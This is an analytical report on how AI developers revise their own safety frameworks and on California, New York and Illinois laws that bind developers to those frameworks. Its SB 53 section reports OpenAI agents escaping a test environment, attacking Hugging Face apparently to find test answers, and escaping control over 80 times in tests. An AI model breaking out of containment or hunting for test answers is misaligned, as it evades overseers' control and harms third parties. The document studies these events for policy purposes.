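A company can change its own safety framework as soon as its management agrees, with no bill, comment period or vote by another institution. The leading developers have been doing this since 2023, and their published revisions are the best available record of how a continuously updated internal policy works in practice. These companies compete with one another, and a single national project would face different incentives.

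### How a framework works

A framework links a capability threshold to a test and a set of safeguards, and names the people who decide. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns known types of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. The policy ties the threshold to safeguards called ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers (AI systems that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers, rewards for outsiders who find ways past them, and security measures for the model's weights.

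The first version of Anthropic's safety policy specified its tests in advance. In October 2024, the company began requiring an argument that a model is far enough below the relevant capability threshold, supported by the best tests available at the time. It did so because its most accurate tests were changing too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow a similar sequence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) monitors a few capability areas, including biology and chemistry, and rates models in each as High or Critical. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses Critical Capability Levels.

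Executives make the final decision. At Anthropic, staff experts draft the risk assessment and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. The board and the trust have to approve the assessment only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

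The same two executives propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record what changed.

### Fifteen versions in three years

The table lists every version of the three companies' safety frameworks up to late 2026, with dates from the companies' own documents. The last column is a judgement about whether each revision required more or less of the company.

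| Version | Date | Days since previous | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | 19 Sep 2023 | – | First version | – |
| Anthropic 2.0 | 15 Oct 2024 | 392 | Adds a threshold for AI research ability; extends the testing interval from three months to six | Mixed |
| Anthropic 2.1 | 31 Mar 2025 | 167 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; drops a duty to define the next level's tests early | Mixed |
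| Anthropic 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard | Looser |
| Anthropic 3.0 | 24 Feb 2026 | 286 | Withdraws the promise to apply safeguards regardless of rivals; adds Risk Reports and public goals | Looser on safeguards, tighter on disclosure |
| Anthropic 3.1 | 2 Apr 2026 | 37 | Defines the AI research threshold more exactly | Clarifying |
| Anthropic 3.2 | 29 Apr 2026 | 27 | Lets the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter |
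| Anthropic 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Redraws the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |
| Anthropic 3.4 | 8 Jul 2026 | 43 | Narrows the AI research threshold; shows unredacted reports to fewer staff; requires disclosure of redactions | Mixed |
| OpenAI 1 (beta) | 18 Dec 2023 | – | First version | – |
| OpenAI 2 | 15 Apr 2025 | 484 | Drops persuasion; says more about misalignment; allows adjustment to rivals | Mixed |
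| Google DeepMind 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | – | First version | – |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 | 4 Feb 2025 | 263 | Adds deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims | Tighter |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | 22 Sep 2025 | 230 | Adds harmful manipulation; widens oversight of internal use | Tighter |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | 17 Apr 2026 | 207 | Raises the security standard for misuse risks; merges two risk areas | Mostly tighter |

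Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026. OpenAI seems not to have issued a third version.

The average interval is 128 days at Anthropic and 233 at Google DeepMind, while OpenAI's only completed interval is 484. Averages flatter Anthropic, because its revisions come in clusters and a day picked at random is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. The average age of the text in force is

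Σ Tᵢ² / (2 Σ Tᵢ),

where Tᵢ is the length of each interval in days. With equal intervals this reduces to T/2, the term in the earlier formula for a rule's age. It gives 132 days for Anthropic and 118 for Google DeepMind, which made fewer than half as many revisions but spaced them evenly. OpenAI's figure is 242. If capability doubles every four months, those ages correspond to about 1.1, 1.0 and 2.0 doublings. The true lag is longer, since the calculation leaves out the time each company spent preparing its revisions.

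It also counts a new definition as equal to a rewrite. Anthropic's major revisions were versions 2.0 and 3.0, which came 497 days apart.

Anthropic's first safety policy required an evaluation every three months, and in 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one three days late. The next version allowed six months. Anthropic argued that the shorter cycle had made its teams test often when they should have been improving their methods. That reason is plausible, but the change still made outsiders wait twice as long for a new assessment.

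The change to the security standard in May 2025 is harder to read as neutral, because Anthropic made it eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Anthropic called the change a minor revision. It argued, perhaps correctly, that the main biological danger at that level came from large numbers of people getting past the safeguards, and that a general technique for doing so was more likely than theft by an employee.

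### A threshold rewritten twice in five months

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the clearest case of a company responding quickly to a failing test. Version 2.2 of its safety framework set a threshold, called AI R&D-4, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to set out the main risks of the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them.

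When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported that confidently ruling out this threshold was becoming difficult and depended on more subjective judgement than it liked. It therefore committed to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It published one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety framework introduced Risk Reports, due every three to six months, on all publicly deployed models and the riskiest internal ones.

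The new threshold in version 3.0 described AI that could compress two years of earlier AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, which might not have the same effect. Anthropic chose the rate of progress 37 days after version 3.0. In the current text's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 81 times.

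In July Anthropic revised this part of the threshold so that a large contribution from AI no longer crosses it unless total progress speeds up. AI tools might do much of the research while other sources of progress slow down, leaving the overall pace unchanged, and Anthropic reasoned that this pace might simply continue. The aim was to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which the company admits has been hard to define. A separate criterion still applies if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at comparable cost.

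The wording of Anthropic's policy mattered within four months. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The central estimate matches the doubling in Anthropic's policy, but the policy measures that doubling against the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed much, which is a higher bar than a historical average. *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish summary of Financial Times reporting, stated on 19 November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

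OpenAI reacted even faster, under an older framework. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development. Its staff had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluations. The framework was almost sixteen months old, but it needed no amendment because its threshold describes what a model can do and doesn't depend on a named test.

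### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework included a category for persuasion. A model would have reached the Critical level if its content could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Version 2 removed the category in April 2025.

OpenAI said it excluded persuasion because the framework covers severe harms of a specific kind and persuasion doesn't meet the definition. According to Fortune (2025), the company planned to handle the risk through its terms of service, limits on the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and monitoring after release. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He agreed that persuasion partly needs a response from society as a whole, but thought OpenAI was still responsible for the extreme case in its earlier threshold. His objection is strong, because a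 model that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything would be a severe danger by most definitions, and terms of service restrain only people who obey them or get caught.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review from the time, welcomed two other parts of the revision, the clearer account of how tests and safeguards fit together and the new attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the reviewer complained that the framework doesn't state how much assurance the safeguards must provide, and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment".

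Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind added a threshold to its own for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes settings, as iTnews reports in *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), a separate document written for regulators that describes how the company's practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It sets risk tiers for four areas, one of which is harmful manipulation. OpenAI had removed a similar risk from its voluntary framework thirteen months earlier.

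### When a rival goes first

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires OpenAI to first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI's safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. Fortune reported that the policy could apply even to a model with Critical risk.

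The argument for such a clause is that if anyone can already use a dangerous model from one company, a second company's safeguards prevent less harm, because attackers will go to the unprotected model. But several developers can use this marginal-risk argument in turn. The first weak release lets the second company lower its safeguards a little, and the third can then cite both releases to justify lowering its own. Each can truthfully say that it added little risk, even as protection falls across the industry. OpenAI's conditions slow this decline, though OpenAI itself decides whether they have been met.

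Anthropic reached a similar position by withdrawing a promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with two lists, one of steps Anthropic expects to take whatever its rivals do and one of more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

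Anthropic justified the change by pointing to a collective action problem. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for and gave up the commitment in advance.

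The policy still contains some commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a model able to automate AI research and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can already make such an argument, Anthropic must match or exceed their overall protection. If one rival adopts a much better safeguard that would be easy to copy, Anthropic must make a serious effort to do as well, but need not delay anything. The policy has no equivalent duty for a close race in which some competitors are careless, where a firm commitment would disadvantage Anthropic most.

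Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. It also writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that the company whose chief executive warns of this race is winning it.

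### Anthropic slows down in November 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several new restraints on 30 November. The company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on more capable successors.

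Anthropic's six-week training delay looks much larger when measured against competition than when measured by the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how much the pause delays dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) puts the median delay at only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates it. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, and the later training run can use any better methods it produces.

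The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept applying it. Lifland estimates that applying it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model separately and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates come from a speculative model with wide uncertainty, and the two analyses aren't independent, but a short wait seems unlikely to cause a long delay if research continues during it.

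Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses the 14-day wait as wholly inadequate. He assumes six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a critical level, so the waits would total 84 days even if all research stopped during each one. Lifland is more favourable, partly because the experiment gives the company practice, but he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

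*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that legislation start with a wait of 60 to 90 days for every frontier company. The wait Amodei adopted for Anthropic alone is less than 15 days. He argues that responsible practices spread because recruits and customers reward them and other companies then copy them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees that this happens but considers even Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate", so copying it would not be enough.

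Anthropic took these steps without issuing a new version of its policy. Version 3.4 already allows the company to pause whenever it chooses, so it could act quickly, but it is also free to resume. Amodei hopes to formalise the steps over time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap had already set a January date for a policy framework on the pace of development.

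### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's September essay called for outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee. *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, describes Anthropic's arrangement. Six METR staff have this access, and the company likens them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

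OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request publication delays. Since the leading companies sometimes release models only a month or two apart, a report delayed even briefly could appear after the model it covers has been replaced.

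Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff can see unreleased models and check whether safeguards operate as described, which nobody can do from a published report. Bank examiners have similar inside access, but they also have legal powers and don't need the bank's consent. METR's staff, by contrast, are at Anthropic because the company invited them.

Anthropic's policy also provides for outside reviews of its Risk Reports. A full review is mandatory when a report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and redactions prevent readers from assessing the report's conclusions. The company's officers, board or trust decide whether each condition applies. The trust can also require a review of all or part of any report, though that review may be private. Reviewers receive an almost unredacted report, and Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days. They can criticise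 the company freely but can't reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. This restriction would probably prevent them from telling the public whether a model had passed a legal compute threshold.

A third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but it does not judge whether the resulting decisions were safe.

### What speed achieved

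| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to make | Under nine months from METR's proposal | Published three months after Anthropic's | Published eight months after Anthropic's |
| How often revisable | At any time; shortest gap 27 days | At any time; only completed gap 484 days | At any time; shortest gap 207 days |
| Who may revise | Board, on a proposal from two executives | Company leadership | Company leadership |
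| Direction so far | More disclosure, weaker promises on safeguards | Mixed | Mostly tighter |
| Outside check | Embedded METR staff and limited reviews | Four embedded assessors with agreed scopes | Little external accountability |

The first row relies on METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which traces the idea of such policies to METR's own work in 2023 and dates the first example to September of that year. The last row's information on Google DeepMind comes from *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review that praises the new security standard but finds the governance section thin.

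Quick revision has kept the content of these policies reasonably current. Anthropic fixed an ambiguous definition in five weeks, while California's legislature would have to pass a new statute to change one. The companies also added risks that received little attention in 2023, such as models that deceive their developers. Setting public goals has sometimes worked too. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its reward programmes combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October, almost three months early, though the company graded the result itself.

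Frequent revision did much more to keep these frameworks current than to make their commitments firm. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly added risks to monitor and information to publish, while their main cuts were to what the company must do once a risk appears. These changes are probably due in part to honest learning, because the companies wrote the early commitments before anyone had tried to keep them. They are also due to competition, which Anthropic gives as the reason for its largest change. Google DeepMind mostly tightened its framework, which shows that frequent revision need not weaken a policy, but that framework gets little outside scrutiny.

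State laws have begun to require developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But a developer that writes its own framework can still comply by revising any rule it would otherwise break before it acts.

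## State laws that bind developers to their own safety frameworks

California was the first state to legally require AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Its SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law sets few safety requirements itself. Each large developer must write, publish and follow its own, so a company can change most of what the law requires of it as soon as its management agrees on new wording.

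### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten matters. They include the company's capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and risks from the company's internal use of its models. The statute doesn't set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be. It requires the company to describe its approach to outside assessment, for example, and a short account of a modest approach seems to be enough.

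The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. By the day it releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and outsiders' role in them. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

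A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same maximum applies to missing documents, unreported incidents and materially misleading statements about compliance, though a statement made reasonably and in good faith is exempt. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

Under SB 53, a developer can therefore keep its framework as current as it wants, but the legal definitions of a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident stay the same until the legislature passes another law. *California's SB 53*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the final bill replaced the attorney general's power to make rules with yearly recommendations to the legislature. One small part can still change without a new statute. The Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal incident-reporting rule in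 place of California's if the federal rule is roughly as strict or stricter, and it must withdraw that acceptance if the federal rule stops meeting that test.

### A safeguard weakened a week before release

A developer's framework might bar the release of a model until two outside teams have tried and failed to get past the model's safeguards against biological weapons. One team might then get through a week before the launch, and the repair might take two months.

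If the company launches anyway, it breaks its framework and risks a penalty of up to $1 million. The heavier duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, so the penalty is at most 0.2% of the company's annual revenue. The company can avoid the penalty by amending its framework seven days before the launch to require only one outside team, which makes the launch compliant. The release report has to summarise the assessments made under the framework, which now requires only one. The public may not see the amendment and the reason for it until 30 days after the change, 23 days after the launch.

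The company still faces some limits, though none requires the new safeguard to be as good as the old one. If it claimed on release day that its safeguards had withstood all outside testing, it would be making a misleading statement. Its framework must also describe how the company revises it, and the company must follow that description. If the framework required changes to be published by the day they take effect, as Anthropic's policy does, an unannounced change would be unlawful for as long as that clause stood. SB 53 also forbids the company to retaliate against employees who work on catastrophic risk for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general.

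Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, though it did so openly. If SB 53 had been in force, it would have allowed Anthropic to make the change just as late and with less openness.

The statute treats stricter and weaker revisions alike. A legislature could instead let stricter revisions take effect at once and require a month's public notice before weaker ones. But someone would have to decide whether each revision was stricter or weaker, and half of the twelve revisions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made by late 2026 were mixed or hard to classify.

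### Alleged breaches and the first lawsuits

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made what seems to be the first public allegation under SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported the group's complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving their developer or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project argued that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that risk level and that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards.

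OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to the safety report it had published with the model, which stated that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had written the rule, and the release depended on OpenAI's own interpretation of it. A court could decide whether that interpretation was right, but only if the attorney general brought the case. The dispute also shows how SB 53 encourages vague commitments. The law penalises a company for breaking a promise but hardly at all for making a vague one, so a developer that makes precise commitments takes on more legal risk.

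A much more serious event followed in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. KQED reported that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released. According to California's account in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. The agents reached five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

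It isn't clear that SB 53 required OpenAI to report any of this. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only if more than 50 people are killed or seriously hurt, or damage exceeds $1 billion. The remaining possibility is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue either way on whether the Hugging Face attack fits that description. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether any incident of the past year had to be reported, and that much of what the public knows comes from companies' voluntary reports.

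Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies mainly on two much older laws, the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and that the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major laboratory has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

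The remedies may explain the choice of law. SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty. The Unfair Competition Law sets a far smaller one, $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, but it also lets the state seek court orders, restitution and the surrender of profits. In November, advocacy groups, which could not have sued for penalties under SB 53, used the Unfair Competition Law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

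Bonta's suit gives some support to Dickinson's view that general law can cover new technologies without amendment. California filed it without needing a new rule, 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. But the state could act only after the attack, and a judgment may be years away.

### The case for "trust but verify"

SB 53 took its "trust but verify" approach from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts convened by Governor Newsom published three months before he signed the law. The Carnegie Endowment guide by Ziosi and colleagues gives the fullest defence of this approach. Because companies hold most of the technical expertise, the state lets them design their own risk management but makes them disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies then check what they report. Ziosi and colleagues present this as a response to the evidence dilemma, because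 a legislature that doesn't yet know which rules would work can use the disclosures to write better ones later.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance and predicts that enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

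The first year supports the critics on verification. According to Xinhua's summary, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that agents had escaped its control over 80 times in tests, but had told the public about only 27 cases. If the figures are right, the state learned of about two-thirds of the incidents through an investigation. Bonta's office had served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). SB 53's routine reports played no visible part in the investigation.

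A deeper objection is that a published promise is not a safety standard. A company that promises little and does exactly that complies with the law, while one that promises a great deal and falls slightly short breaks it, even though the second may be much safer. Ziosi and colleagues partly accept that SB 53 needs to grow. They call it a first step, and want California to get better at evaluating models and to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 is quite defensible as a way of gathering evidence for a later law, but it is much weaker as protection until California passes that law.

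### New York and Illinois

Like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act requires developers to write a safety framework and lets the state penalise them for not following it. The main difference for regulatory lag is that New York created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can issue rules to fill gaps or add reporting duties without waiting for the legislature. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The RAISE Act doesn't require independent audits, and its duties start on 1 January 2027, a year after California's.

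The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 forbade large developers to release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was a broad, substantive standard of the kind that goes out of date slowly. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that removed it and brought the law close to SB 53.

Illinois's SB 315 also keeps the framework model but requires large developers to undergo independent audits. Audits make a company more likely to follow its framework, but a company that weakens its framework beforehand will still pass if it meets the weaker version.

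### How long California took to respond

The Hugging Face attack showed that SB 53 defines a reportable incident too narrowly. California's response time can be measured from the day OpenAI disclosed the attack.

| Date | Step | Days since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI discloses the attack | 0 |
| 21 August 2026 | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 | 31 |
| 18 September 2026 | Governor Newsom signs Executive Order N-9-26 | 59 |
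| 18 November 2026 | The state publishes its recommendations | 120 |
| 7 December 2026 | Legislators introduce AB 1 and SB 27 | 139 |
| 1 January 2028 | Usual start date for a law passed in 2027 | 529 |

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California for monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation and for stronger cybersecurity rules, according to *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026). An expert told Fortune (2026) that the company might want to prevent a catastrophe, but that the request could also protect its lead by hindering competitors. Both motives are plausible, and the proposal would have covered the stage where the July attack began.

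The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the state's Government Operations Agency 59 days to advise on four changes: outside verifiers stationed inside laboratories, independent checks on companies' frameworks and reports, a verified way to shut down a frontier model, and a wider definition of critical safety incidents. FPF reports that the vetoed SB 1047 would have required a shutdown capability, and that critics called this requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. California left it out of SB 53 but was considering it again within a year of that law's signing.

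The recommendations that Governor Newsom of California published on 18 November went beyond the order's questions. They propose that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards, and that it gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their own successors. The administration had thus accepted the critics' main complaint fourteen months after Newsom signed SB 53.

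Legislators introduced bills 19 days later, 139 days after the disclosure. That is about a quarter of the expected total delay, and the ordinary legislative calendar accounts for the other 390 days. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* gives 4 January 2027 as the start of the session, and a non-urgent law passed that year takes effect the following January. The process delay D in the earlier formula is therefore a little over 17 months, which is 4.3 doublings of capability if capability doubles every four months and 2.5 if it doubles every seven.

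An urgency measure needs a two-thirds vote and takes effect once the governor signs it. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and it came into force on 1 January 2026, so an urgency measure on the same schedule would save about three months. To save more, the legislature would have to vote early in the session.

California moved fast by legislative standards, with a governor, an attorney general and the company at fault all asking for change. Few corrections to a statute will have that much support, so 17 months is probably close to the best case for an ordinary bill.

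### What AB 1 would add

AB 1, which Bauer-Kahan wrote, would rename SB 53 the ASSURE Act and correct several of its faults at once.

| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute that makes a model a frontier model | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Developers spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |
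| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
| When risk assessments are due | Summary published by the day of release; internal-use summaries usually every three months | Before internal use and before release |
| Regular outside check | None | Evaluators assigned by the state and embedded in large developers |

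The bill would also widen the definition of an incident to include losses of control like those of summer 2026, and let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders. The new spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that has no revenue because it has no product to sell. Mowshowitz adds that AB 1 treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. He strongly endorses the bill and thinks it brings SB 53 closer to what the law should have been from the start.

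In the earlier example of a safeguard weakened a week before release, embedded evaluators would be in the building when management amended the framework, so the state could learn of the change before the launch. The developer would also have to assess the model before its own staff began using it, when there is less commercial pressure to go ahead.

However, most of the bill's numbers and definitions would again be fixed by statute. If evaluators found after a year that the 10^25 threshold was too high, or that a new kind of incident fell outside the definition, California would have to amend the law on the same legislative calendar.

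### SB 27 and limits that move

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would give the state power to adjust some requirements itself. Developers would publish monthly reports on their models and how they divide computing resources between researching safety and advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. White reports that the Office of Emergency Services could limit the deployment of frontier models and require a company to do more research into their risks.

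The bill's main tool is a cap on the share of a company's compute used for AI research and development. Mowshowitz lists three others: minimum spending on safety and security, a delay before a company may use a new model for AI research, and possibly limits on how fast or how far capabilities may advance. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* calls these "speed limits". The statute would define the kinds of limit, and the government would set their levels over time.

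That arrangement could cut the lag considerably. If an agency reconsidered a limit every six months and needed three months to change it, the knowledge behind the limit would be six months old on average. With a four-month doubling time, that is 1.5 doublings. These figures are invented, but even a fairly slow agency would do better than California, which needs 17 months for a new statute, not counting the time between revisions.

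Choosing the right quantity to limit is harder. If a cap limits only the share of compute, the amount allowed grows with the company's total. A company allowed to use 20% of its chips for AI research could use 20,000 if it owned 100,000, and 200,000 if it owned a million. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee whom Mowshowitz cites, supports other parts of the bill but worries about fractional compute caps. Companies would also have an incentive to label research as safety work, and many projects serve both purposes, so the cap's effectiveness would depend heavily on the evaluators who check the monthly reports.

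Officials with delegated power can loosen rules as easily as they can tighten them. The governor appoints the head of the Office of Emergency Services, and a new governor takes office in January 2027, so the limits could change with the administration. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 but writes that he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, because he would have worried too much about poor or overly aggressive implementation. He changed his mind because he thinks recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. If it is that close, even SB 27 could take effect too late, unless it passed as an urgency measure.

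### Auditors who don't exist yet

Outside checks need qualified auditors, and California has only begun to organise the profession. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom had signed the session's bills on independent audits by mid-September 2026. SB 813 creates a system for certifying independent verification organisations, which would assess AI models for safety risks. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

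Neither system is operating yet. Newsom's September order, intended to speed them up, gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations and until 1 December 2027 to complete the first requirements of the auditor law. The December deadline is nearly fifteen months after he signed the bill. Organisations can't apply for certification until they know the criteria, so the first certified verifiers will probably start work well after May.

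This enforcement lag could also limit AB 1. If the bill takes effect in January 2028, the state will need evaluators who understand frontier models and don't depend on the companies for income. OpenAI and Anthropic had outside evaluators on site in late 2026, but they came from a handful of small organisations.

### Approving changes in advance

US medical-device law has another way to let a product change quickly without leaving all the choices to its maker. The maker of a device that needs clearance must normally return to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before changing it significantly. For software, that could mean a new application each time it is retrained on new data. In December 2022 Congress wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change control plan, which the maker submits with the device.

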